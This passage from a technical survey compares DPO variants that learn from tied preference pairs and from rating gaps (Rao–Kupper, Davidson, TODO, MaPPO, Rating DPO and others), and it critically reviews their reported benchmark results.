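| Rao–Kupper, α = 0.5 | σ(α − d) | σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Rao–Kupper, α = ln 3 | σ(α − d) | σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | σ(−d/2) | σ(−d/2) − ½ | 0.44 | −0.06 |

A win always widens the margin. A tie narrows it, whichever answer is ahead, and has no effect when the margin is zero. Since every margin is zero at the start of training, ties do nothing until training on other pairs has moved the policy. (GraphDPO, a method for rankings of several answers, gives ties no gradient at all.)

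The threshold also affects pairs with a clear winner. On those pairs, the Rao–Kupper loss is DPO with a fixed offset, so the margin has to exceed α before the predicted probability of a win rises above one half. Other methods use the judge's scores to set a different offset for each pair.

Like the DPO loss, the tie loss depends only on the margin, so it doesn't prevent likelihood displacement and can't replace a penalty such as DPO-Positive's.

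### A tie as two opposite wins

Apart from a constant, the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie is the sum of the losses for "answer 1 wins" and "answer 2 wins". A tie therefore has the same effect on training as two opposite judgements of the same pair, even though a tie can mean that everyone finds the answers equal and opposite judgements mean that opinion is divided.

The Davidson model with ν = 1 is even closer to plain DPO. Its three probabilities factor into

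σ(d/2)², 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) and σ(−d/2)²

for a win, a tie and a loss. These are the probabilities that two independent Bradley–Terry judges, each seeing half the margin, both choose answer 1, disagree, or both choose answer 2. Taking logarithms shows that DPO-D gives the same result as plain DPO with half the β, on a dataset that lists every win twice and every tie once in each direction. A developer can therefore reproduce DPO-D at this setting by relabelling the data, without changing the loss.

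This also helps interpret experiments that train plain DPO on ties with an arbitrary winner. If a fair coin picks those winners, plain DPO's average loss at some β equals DPO-D's at 2β, up to a constant factor. Any large difference between the two then comes from the one-sided labels.

### Translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on machine translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. In each tied pair, plain DPO treated the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner, while DPO-RK and DPO-D treated the two as tied.

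The summaries came from an existing dataset in which every pair had a winner. Chen and colleagues first used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the whole dataset. For each post, they then treated the pair with the smallest margin as a tie, so about 15 per cent of the pairs became ties. They used PairRM, a reward model, to compare the trained models' summaries with 256 human-written ones.

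They trained each method with a range of β values. The table shows each method's best score and the lowest KL divergence at which it reached that score. For summaries, it also shows a run that stayed close to the reference model.

| Training | Chinese–English BLEURT, best | KL | Summary win rate, best (%) | KL | Summary win rate, low KL (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
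| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 58.6 | 4.5 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0 | 12.5 | 65.6 | 6.2 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 64.8 | 6.8 |

The table leaves out one DPO run on clear pairs, at β = 0.1, which scored 67.7 on BLEURT. Its translations were three times too long, and its score on COMET, a second metric, fell well below the starting model's.

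On Chinese–English translation, adding ties lowered plain DPO's best score from 67.1 to 66.6. The tie-aware losses matched DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with less than half the KL divergence from the reference model. On summarization, they did not raise the best win rate, but their win rate was about six points higher than DPO's when the trained model stayed close to the reference model. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but runs at neighbouring values of β show a similar lead.

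French–English translation is an exception, though it is omitted from the paper's summary of its results. Plain DPO with ties reached a BLEURT score of 76.4 and a COMET score of 86.5 at a KL divergence of 8.5. These scores are almost the same as those of DPO's best run on clear pairs (76.5 and 86.5, at a KL divergence of 10.7). DPO-RK's best BLEURT score was 76.6, but that run had a KL divergence of 13.3, a COMET score of 85.7 and translations that were 20 per cent too long. The training set had only about 800 pairs, which may be too few to compare the methods reliably.

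### Why ties hurt plain DPO

Comparing plain DPO at β with DPO-D at 2β suggests that the tied pairs themselves do little harm. For Chinese–English translation, plain DPO with ties scored 66.6 at β = 0.4, with a KL divergence of 18.2, while DPO-D scored 67.1 at β = 0.8, with a KL divergence of 13.3. On summaries, plain DPO had a win rate of 57.4 per cent at β = 0.1, compared with 66.0 per cent for DPO-D at β = 0.2, though DPO-D had also moved further from the reference model. Both methods trained on the same pairs, so plain DPO's lower scores probably come from its one-sided labels for ties.

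In a related test on summaries, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser of every tied pair. All these runs used β = 0.3.

| Training | Summary win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 63.7 |
| DPO, with ties in their original order | 58.6 |
| DPO, with ties reversed | 60.9 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 68.0 |
| DPO-D, with ties | 68.8 |

Reversing the labels on these pairs made no clear difference, which supports treating them as ties. Adding them to the clear pairs, in either order, made plain DPO perform worse. The 2024 version of the paper leaves out a comparison with plain DPO trained on each tie in both directions. By the equivalence above, that method should do as well as DPO-D at the right β.

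### Ties as regularisation

Ties also tend to keep the policy closer to the reference model, even under plain DPO. Adding them cut the KL divergence from 51.0 to 15.5 on Chinese–English translation (β = 0.5) and from 10.0 to 4.5 on summaries (β = 0.3). However, the divergence rose in three of the runs on French translation and summaries.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the ideal DPO policy. If a share γ of judges prefer y_1, that policy satisfies

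π(y_1|x) / π(y_2|x) = [π_ref(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)] × (γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β).

When 62 per cent of judges prefer y_1 and β = 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities should become about 130 times as large as under the reference model. When judges split evenly, the last factor is 1, so the ratio should not change. This is the case for half of the pairs in the translation data. Measurements during training fit this account. When the data included ties, plain DPO's margins on tied pairs hardly moved, and its margins on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties.

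### Telling ties from wins

A model trained with a tie-aware loss can also classify new pairs by choosing the most probable of win, tie and loss. With Chen and colleagues' settings, the Rao–Kupper rule predicts a tie when the margin is smaller than 0.85 in either direction, and the Davidson rule when it is smaller than 1.39. They tested both rules on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese–English translations not used in training. All models in the table used β = 0.1.

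| Decision rule | Training | Accuracy on clear pairs (%) | On tied pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| Rao–Kupper | DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Rao–Kupper | DPO-RK | 74.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs only | 84.4 | 46.3 | 65.3 |
| Davidson | DPO, clear and tied pairs | 59.1 | 82.8 | 71.0 |
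| Davidson | DPO-D | 79.6 | 67.9 | 73.8 |

Always guessing a tie would be 50 per cent accurate overall. The tie-aware models have the highest overall accuracy, but they classify fewer clear pairs correctly than DPO trained only on clear pairs.

DPO does badly on the tied pairs because it has learned strong preferences between translations that BLEURT scores as equal. Its average margin on tied pairs was 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so it gave many of them a predicted win probability close to 0 or 1. For DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3.

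DPO-RK's overall accuracy falls from 73.1 to 58.5 per cent as β rises from 0.1 to 1. Almost all of the drop is on ties, where accuracy falls from 71.7 to 43.5 per cent, compared with a fall from 74.5 to 73.4 per cent on clear pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that staying close to the reference model makes it harder to rank answers. A simpler explanation is that β multiplies the log-ratios, so a larger β turns the same small difference into a bigger margin, and more ties cross the fixed threshold.

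The test is also easier than real use because it includes only two kinds of pairs from 32 translations, the best with the worst and the two most alike, and no pairs that differ moderately.

### Replacing clear pairs with ties

Chen and colleagues added ties to the clear pairs, so their tie-aware methods trained on more data than DPO did with clear pairs alone. Guo and colleagues kept the total fixed at 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and made 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of them ties. This is a harder test because each tie must be at least as useful as the clear pair it replaces.

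The experiments started with versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B that had already had supervised fine-tuning on chat data. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 69.33 | 69.33 | 71.06 | 71.06 |
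| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO scores higher than DPO in every row, but ties can't explain all of its lead, since it is also ahead when the data contains none. Without ties, TODO is just DPO with a fixed offset. On Llama 3, the best TODO score is only 0.07 points above the starting model's. The Mistral scores are erratic, with DPO gaining more than four points when 10 per cent of the pairs become ties and losing more than five as the share rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Unstable training seems a more likely cause than the ties.

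Guo and colleagues also measured how often Mistral ranked the better answer first in 1,500 held-out pairs.

| Training data | DPO (%) | TODO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40 | 77.20 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00 | 76.40 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.47 | 76.80 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.33 | 78.47 |

On UltraFeedback, replacing a fifth of the clear pairs with ties lowered TODO's accuracy by 0.8 points, or 12 test pairs. On Chatbot Arena, where the ties came from human votes, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so either change could be due to chance.

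These TODO scores match the α = 0.1 results in the paper's sweep of thresholds. With the main setting of 0.5, accuracy fell from 77.33 to 76.87 per cent on UltraFeedback and rose from 77.53 to 77.87 on Chatbot Arena, both smaller changes than at α = 0.1. The UltraFeedback test set contains no ties, and the model never predicts one at either threshold, so this test only measures whether it puts the two answers in the right order.

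On RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs from outside UltraFeedback, TODO's average score is higher than DPO's in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. Nearly all of this lead comes from one of the benchmark's five categories, which is made up of earlier preference datasets and where TODO is 5 to 12 points ahead. Averaged over the other four categories and all eight comparisons, the two methods score the same.

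Whether TODO beats DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, depends on the judge or the settings. Guo and colleagues report that TODO beat DPO on every training set with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. In a separate comparison on Mistral with GPT-4o as judge, DPO scored 5.94 and TODO 5.85 after training on UltraFeedback data without ties. With 20 per cent ties in the training data, DPO scored 5.55 and TODO 5.96.

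### When the threshold is too high

Some TODO runs diverged at higher thresholds:

| Threshold α | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.33 | 76.87 | 77.53 | 77.87 |
| 0.8 | Diverged | 75.47 | 77.27 | 76.40 |
| 1.2 | Diverged | 75.33 | Diverged | Diverged |

Guo and colleagues suggest that a high threshold makes the gradient vanish, but the weight on a clear pair is σ(α − d), which grows with α. A better explanation may be that a higher threshold requires larger margins. Guo and colleagues trained with β = 0.01, so a margin of 1.2 requires a log-ratio difference of 120. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 1.10, but with β of at least 0.04 and usually much higher.

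On UltraFeedback, the runs with ties didn't diverge even at the two higher thresholds, as one would expect if ties limit how far the policy moves. But on Chatbot Arena, training with ties still diverged at α = 1.2.

### What forced choices do to preference strength

If the people who collect the data don't let judges declare a tie, some of the recorded wins are guesses. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects the learned reward. They assume that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and that a judge who sees no difference picks a winner at random. The recorded probability that answer 1 wins is then

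σ(d − α) + ½P(tie).

A Bradley–Terry model trained on these labels underestimates every preference. With α = ln 3, it learns a margin of 0.38 when the true margin is 0.5, and 2.54 when the true margin is 3. The shortfall can't exceed log((e^α + e^(−α))/2), which is 0.51 for this α, but it is about a quarter of the true margin when that margin is small.

The effect of forced choices depends on which model describes the judges. If they follow the Davidson model with ν = 1, forced choices give answer 1 a win probability of σ(d/2), so the learned margins are exactly half the true ones. Halving β fully corrects this. Under the Rao–Kupper model, weak preferences shrink proportionally more than strong ones, so no single value of β can correct them all.

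For existing datasets without ties, Liu and colleagues use a variant of DPO with an offset, which corrects the loss using the estimated shortfall. They also had open language models label ties in a preference dataset, and report that training with the Rao–Kupper model did better than training with the Bradley–Terry model. They name the lack of human-labelled ties to test on as the main limitation of their work.

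The assumption that judges guess at random may also be wrong. A judge who sees no difference in quality may choose the longer or more confident answer. Training on these guesses then makes the model favor length or confidence.

### Using ties to remove misleading preferences

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call a feature such as length spurious if it correlates with the preferred responses in the training data but doesn't make them better. They prove that DPO puts weight on spurious features even with unlimited data, for policies that score responses by a weighted sum of features. They propose ties as a remedy.

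Tie training leaves the DPO loss unchanged. It adds pairs of equally good answers to the data and either picks the winner at random or lists each pair in both directions. Suppose one of two equally good answers is longer, and the policy's preference for length gives it a margin of 2. The DPO loss is 0.13 when the longer answer is labeled the winner and 2.13 when the shorter one is, an average of 1.13. A policy that ignores length would have a loss of 0.69 either way, so training reduces the preference for length. A preference for quality is unaffected, because the two answers don't differ in quality.

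A blog post on the research, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommended hotels. The right choice depended on features such as price and star rating. In the training data, irrelevant features such as the street number predicted the right choice almost perfectly. The tests kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

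| Training data | Correlation kept (%) | Removed (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant features | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in irrelevant features | 92 | 83 | 87 |

These models trained on more data because the ties were added to the clear pairs. The extra data is unlikely to explain the gain, since the kind of tie made a ten-point difference in the reversed test. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on reversed correlations stayed at about 25 per cent as the number of clear pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. However, the hotel task is artificial, and correlations in real preference data are rarely this strong.

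In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties help most. A tie with a zero margin has no gradient, so training on it can't correct anything. For linear policies, and under further assumptions about how the tied answers differ, they show that the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. So they train with DPO first, then select the ties with the largest margins under the resulting policy. This reduced the policy's reliance on spurious features about as much as training on a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

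For their summaries, Chen and colleagues instead chose the pairs with the smallest margins. A small margin makes it more plausible that the two summaries are equally good, but leaves little for a tie label to correct. A large margin may reflect a real difference in quality, so a developer who selects by large margins needs separate evidence that the answers are equally good.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in style and always labels them against the bias in the clear pairs. It weights them so that the average difference in style across the whole dataset is zero at the start of training. This corrects a known bias directly, whereas random labels can also reduce biases that nobody has identified. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

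### How a pair becomes a tie

The meaning of a tie depends on how the pair got its label. Researchers have used at least six methods:

- **Equal scores.** Guo and colleagues count two UltraFeedback answers as tied if their overall scores are the same. The score combines several qualities, so one answer may be more truthful and the other more helpful. A finer scale would also produce fewer ties.
- **Nearest metric values.** Chen and colleagues take the two translations with the closest BLEURT scores. This produces a tie for every sentence, even if the closest two still differ noticeably.
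- **Conflicting metrics.** For the version published in 2025, Chen and colleagues added further experiments. Chen's slides on that version describe one in which ties are translations that different metrics rank differently. These pairs may involve real trade-offs between qualities.
- **Correct answers.** In a mathematics experiment from the same slides, the model solves each GSM8K problem eight times. If all eight solutions are correct, a random two of them form a tie. This says nothing about which solution explains the problem better, but it avoids pushing down a correct one. The slides report higher accuracy than with DPO and attribute it to the model keeping more of its correct answers.
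- **Deliberate edits.** Moya, Matlia and colleagues alter the style of a preferred response and pair it with the original. The pair is a tie only if the edit leaves the content intact.
- **Human votes.** Chatbot Arena's visitors can declare a tie themselves. A tie vote may also come from someone who hasn't read the answers closely enough to see a difference.

Reward models can also disagree about two answers that they rate equally on average. Liu and colleagues cite a pair of answers about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one a list of interpretations and the other a rambling passage about homelessness. Across ten reward models, the average difference in reward was 0.0, but the standard deviation was 0.36, so some models preferred the list and others the passage.

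None of these losses can represent a verdict that both answers are bad. Chatbot Arena has offered voters a separate button for this, but the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give a tie between two useless answers the same weight as a tie between two excellent ones with the same margin. If one of two useless answers has become less likely than the other, training on the tie makes it more likely again. A verdict that both are bad is a reason to make both less likely, which requires a label for each answer's own quality as well as for the comparison.

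## Using how much better one answer is

Scoring each answer separately is one way to tell two useless answers from two excellent ones. Many preference datasets already contain such scores, because a model rated every answer before anyone formed pairs. DPO uses the scores only to decide which answer won, so pairs scored 9 and 8.5, 3 and 2.5, or 9 and 2 all get the same label. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that pushing the answers apart makes sense only for the pair scored 9 and 2. The policy should imitate both answers if both are good, and move away from both if both are bad.

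*MaPPO* gives an example in which both answers are good. The question is how many minutes a printer needs to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers give 11.76, rounded to 12, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the preferred answer's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected one's from −43.4 to −443.2.

The rating gap g, the difference between the two scores, is only 0.04 for this pair. A loss that includes g can treat this pair differently from a pair with a clear winner. But g cannot distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones, since scores of 9 and 8.5 have the same gap as 3 and 2.5. The methods below use only the gap, and Viano and colleagues leave using the individual scores as an open problem.

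### A required margin

DPO with an offset subtracts a number Δ from the margin:

L = −log σ(d − Δ), with Δ = α f(g).

Here f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the offset. When α = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's. SimPO's target margin and the Rao–Kupper threshold have the same role as the offset, but each is constant across pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes SimPO and the offset method as a single loss.

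*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* derives the loss by adding Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The preferred response's noisy reward is then higher with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and higher by more than Δ with probability σ(d − Δ).

The experiments used α = 1 and the logarithm for f, which makes the offset negative for any gap below 1. At the start of training, a pair with gap g then has a weight of g/(1 + g), whereas DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09, and a gap of 1.5 gives 0.6. In the film-review task, two reviews with the same sentiment differ by less than 0.5 points, so their offset is below −0.69. Reviews with opposite sentiment have offsets between 0 and 0.69. With these settings, the method works largely by reducing the influence of close pairs.

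For film reviews, the paper trained GPT-2 Large with 14 values of β and sampled twice from each model. It then looked for the samples that no other sample beat on both reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of these came from the offset method, and with 7,500 pairs, 66 per cent did. When the task was reducing toxic text, the offset method almost halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as the offset method. The evidence on summaries is weaker. In direct comparisons on 100 posts, the offset method won between 48 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the sampling temperature, and each figure has a standard error of about five points.

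### A target for the margin

The offset loss keeps falling as the margin grows past Δ. Nvidia's Reward-aware Preference Optimization instead treats the gap as a value to match. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced it because DPO kept widening the margin even when the rejected response was nearly as good, and so made the model "unlearn" good answers. With p = σ(d) for the policy's predicted win probability and q = σ(ηg) for the one implied by the scores, the loss is

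L = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The constant η converts score points into reward. Training adjusts the margin in proportion to q − p, so it lowers the margin when the margin exceeds ηg. For a score gap g of 1.5 and η = 1, q is 0.82, and training proceeds as if 82 of 100 judges had chosen y_w. As ηg goes to infinity, the loss becomes DPO's.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses a squared error, L = (d − g)², with scores from a reward model. Its method, distilled DPO, needs no labels because any two scored answers have a gap. The earlier IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) has the same form, with a target of ½ for every pair.

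Fisch and colleagues justify a finite target by proving that, if no answer appears in more than one pair and every answer has its own parameter, DPO pushes the probability of rejected answers towards zero at any β. Changing β only affects how fast this happens. A finite target removes the incentive to push this probability to zero, but both losses still depend only on d, so they don't prevent likelihood displacement on a single pair.

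Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO on 160,000 pairs, then with three rounds of the new loss on 300,000 pairs. Both stages included a small supervised term.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (%) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
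| IFEval (%) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The jump on IFEval is large, but the later rounds changed the loss and also used more pairs, a looser quality filter and a new reference model each time. The report gives no scores for further rounds of DPO.

A later Nvidia experiment, in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, isolates the effect of the loss function. It used one reward model to label the pairs, calculate the gaps and score the results, so the gaps were exact by construction. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the 8B model.

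| Loss | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 77.0 |
| Reward-aware, KL form | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 80.9 |
| Reward-aware, squared form | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 73.7 |

Even with exact gaps, the KL form did about as well as DPO, and the squared form, which is distilled DPO's loss, did clearly worse. The preferred response was the best of several samples, and the rejected response was a random sample. This probably left few near-ties, where the gap should matter most.

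### A smaller push on the rejected response

MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by the gap, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β[h(y_w) − g h(y_l)]).

When the gap is 1, the method is the same as DPO. When the gap is 0.04, the push against the rejected response is only 1/25 as strong as the push toward the preferred one, so training on nearly tied pairs is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

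Unlike the offset and target losses, this loss depends on more than the margin. With β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a loss of 0.53, while −4 and −9, which have the same margin, give 0.67. On the printer question, the preferred answer's log-probability rose from −14.3 to −10.4. The log-probability of the rejected answer, which was also correct, still fell to −321.1.

MaPPO stands for maximum a posteriori preference optimization. It adds a prior to the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but the prior's form was chosen so that the sum simplifies to the loss above. According to the paper, other forms would also work. The scaling also stops β log Z(x) from cancelling. MaPPO drops the leftover term, (1 − g)β log Z(x), by defining the reward as βh(y).

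The reported gains are large. Each pair contains the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest out of eight sampled for the same prompt.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO (%) | MaPPO (%) | Arena-Hard, DPO (%) | MaPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
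| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled and have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.7 points. The best and worst of eight answers should rarely be close in quality, so part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty on all rejected responses. Training with a constant factor for every pair would test this, but the main results don't include such a run.

### Rating DPO

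Viano and colleagues build the ratings into the objective from which DPO is derived. Here r̂(x, y) is an answer's rating, and r(x, y) is the unknown reward behind the judge's labels.

1. Let the policy maximise the expected value of r + (β/β₁)r̂, minus β times the KL divergence.
2. The best policy is then π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β + r̂/β₁)/Z(x).
3. Solving for the unknown reward gives r = βh(y) + β log Z(x) − (β/β₁)r̂.
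4. In the Bradley–Terry model Z(x) cancels, and the loss is

L = −log σ(d − (β/β₁)g).

This is DPO with an offset, where f is the plain gap and α = β/β₁. The derivation also lets the ratings be interpreted as a second reward, in addition to the one behind the labels. If the two rewards agree, the policy is optimal for a single reward with a KL coefficient of ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is 0.05 when β and β₁ are both 0.1. Rating DPO should therefore move further from the reference model than DPO at the same β.

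For a pair with a margin of 0.5 and a rating gap of 1.5, the loss with β₁ = β is −log σ(0.5 − 1.5) = 1.31, compared with 0.47 under DPO. The pair's weight rises from 0.38 under DPO to 0.73.

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence, so a larger value suits ratings that are less trusted. The value also depends on the rating scale, since a 100-point scale needs a β₁ ten times as large as a 10-point scale. But when β₁ is very small, the ratings at first hardly affect how much each pair counts. For example, at β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.01, a gap of 1.5 becomes an offset of 15 and a gap of 0.5 becomes an offset of 5, so both pairs start with a weight above 0.99.

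The paper's second method, Rating IPO, replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss (d − (β/β₁)g − ½)². When β₁ = β, this is distilled DPO with every target raised by ½.

### The maximum-likelihood version

ML-RDPO, the third method, treats the label and the rating gap as two separate measurements of the same reward difference. It assumes that the label follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the rating gap follows a normal distribution centred on the true difference, with variance V. Given the prompt and the two answers, errors in one are independent of errors in the other. The negative log-likelihood is then, up to a constant,

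L = −log σ(d) + (g − d)²/(2V).

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the weighted loss from distilled DPO. A small V means that the ratings are accurate, so the second term pulls strongly towards the gap. As V grows, the total loss approaches the DPO loss. For the example pair with V = 1, the terms are 0.47 and 0.50, so the total loss is 0.97.

The table compares the losses on this pair, with η = 1 and β₁ = β. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin widens, so a negative push narrows the margin.

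| Loss | Loss at d = 0.5 | Push at d = 0.5 | Push at d = 3 | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.05 | None |
| Offset, log of the gap | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.07 | None |
| Rating DPO | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.18 | None |
| Reward-aware, KL form | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 1.5 |
| Distilled DPO | 1.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 1.5 |
| Rating IPO | 2.25 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.0 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 1 | 0.97 | 1.38 | −1.45 | 1.66 |

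### What the guarantees assume

For Rating DPO, Viano and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall, meaning how far it falls below the best policy on the KL-regularised objective. They assume that:

- labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and some maximum R;
- both answers in a pair are independent samples from the same distribution;
- the model can represent the best policy for any reward in that range;
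- training finds the lowest loss among policies for which d − (β/β₁)g stays between −R and R.

Let E_rating be the mean squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward differences. Let E_DPO be the corresponding bound for learning from N labels alone, which is proportional to R²e^(4R)/N. With β₁ = β E_rating/E_DPO, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√(C × min(E_DPO, E_rating)),

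where C is large if the data cover some possible policy badly. Good ratings therefore improve the bound, and bad ones leave it no worse than DPO's. But the right β₁ depends on two quantities that nobody knows in practice. E_rating also doesn't shrink with more data, so with enough pairs the labels alone give an equally good bound.

For ML-RDPO the bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

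√(C × min(R²e^R, R² + V)/N).

With R = 5 and V = 1, the two quantities inside the minimum are about 3,700 and 26, so reaching the same bound from labels alone would take about 140 times as many pairs. These are upper bounds, so DPO may need far fewer pairs than its bound implies. The result also requires that rating errors average out to zero and that the ratings use the same units as the Bradley–Terry reward. A rater who consistently overrates long answers violates the first condition.

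### Win rates on three models

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' answers against GPT-4's. Their charts show the following winners among nine methods, which also included SimPO, IPO, distilled DPO and MaPPO.

| Starting model | Best on AlpacaEval | Best on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward-aware Preference Optimization | Rating DPO |
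| Mistral-7B | ML-RDPO | Rating DPO |
| Zephyr-7B | ML-RDPO | Rating DPO |

Rating DPO came second or third on AlpacaEval each time, which makes it the most consistent method in this comparison. The paper gives exact figures for its search over settings on Zephyr-7B, with standard errors of 0.5 to 1.5 points.

| Rating DPO, β₁ | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | ML-RDPO, V | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
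| 1 | 11.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 | 23.4 | 1/10 | 17.7 |
| 1/40 | 17.8 | 1/50 | 19.1 |
| 1/100 | 16.0 | 1/100 | 23.5 |
| 1/125 | 15.2 | 1/200 | 19.6 |

The starting model scored 15.1. (The paper's caption names the starting model as the opponent, but it would then score 50 against itself, so the opponent was probably GPT-4.)

These figures give some reason to doubt the baselines. At β₁ = 1 the offset is only a tenth of the gap, so the loss is close to DPO's, yet training made the model worse. DPO may therefore have been badly tuned too. It ran at a default β and learning rate, while each new method had a search over five values. The 2.4 per cent for ML-RDPO at V = 1 is also hard to explain, since each part of that loss can be used alone.

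At its best setting, V = 1/100, ML-RDPO hardly uses the labels. On the example pair, the rating term's push is 100 and the DPO term's is 0.38. The loss is then almost a multiple of distilled DPO's loss. Viano and colleagues trained distilled DPO at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, so the learning rate could account for much of ML-RDPO's lead.

The comparison with Nvidia's method also needs care, because the paper writes that loss with the two distributions swapped. If the experiments used the swapped form, they tested a different loss, whose gradient shrinks on pairs the policy ranks very wrongly.

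The best settings did not carry over to smaller models. For SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, the best β₁ was 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the larger models. Nothing in the theory implies that trust in the ratings should depend on model size. Rating DPO won over 90 per cent of comparisons with the starting model at all three SmolLM2 sizes.

### Judging which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, learn margins without scores. A judge sees two labelled pairs, possibly with different prompts, and decides which preference is stronger. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes the offset for the stronger one:

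L = −log σ(d_strong − clip(d_weak)).

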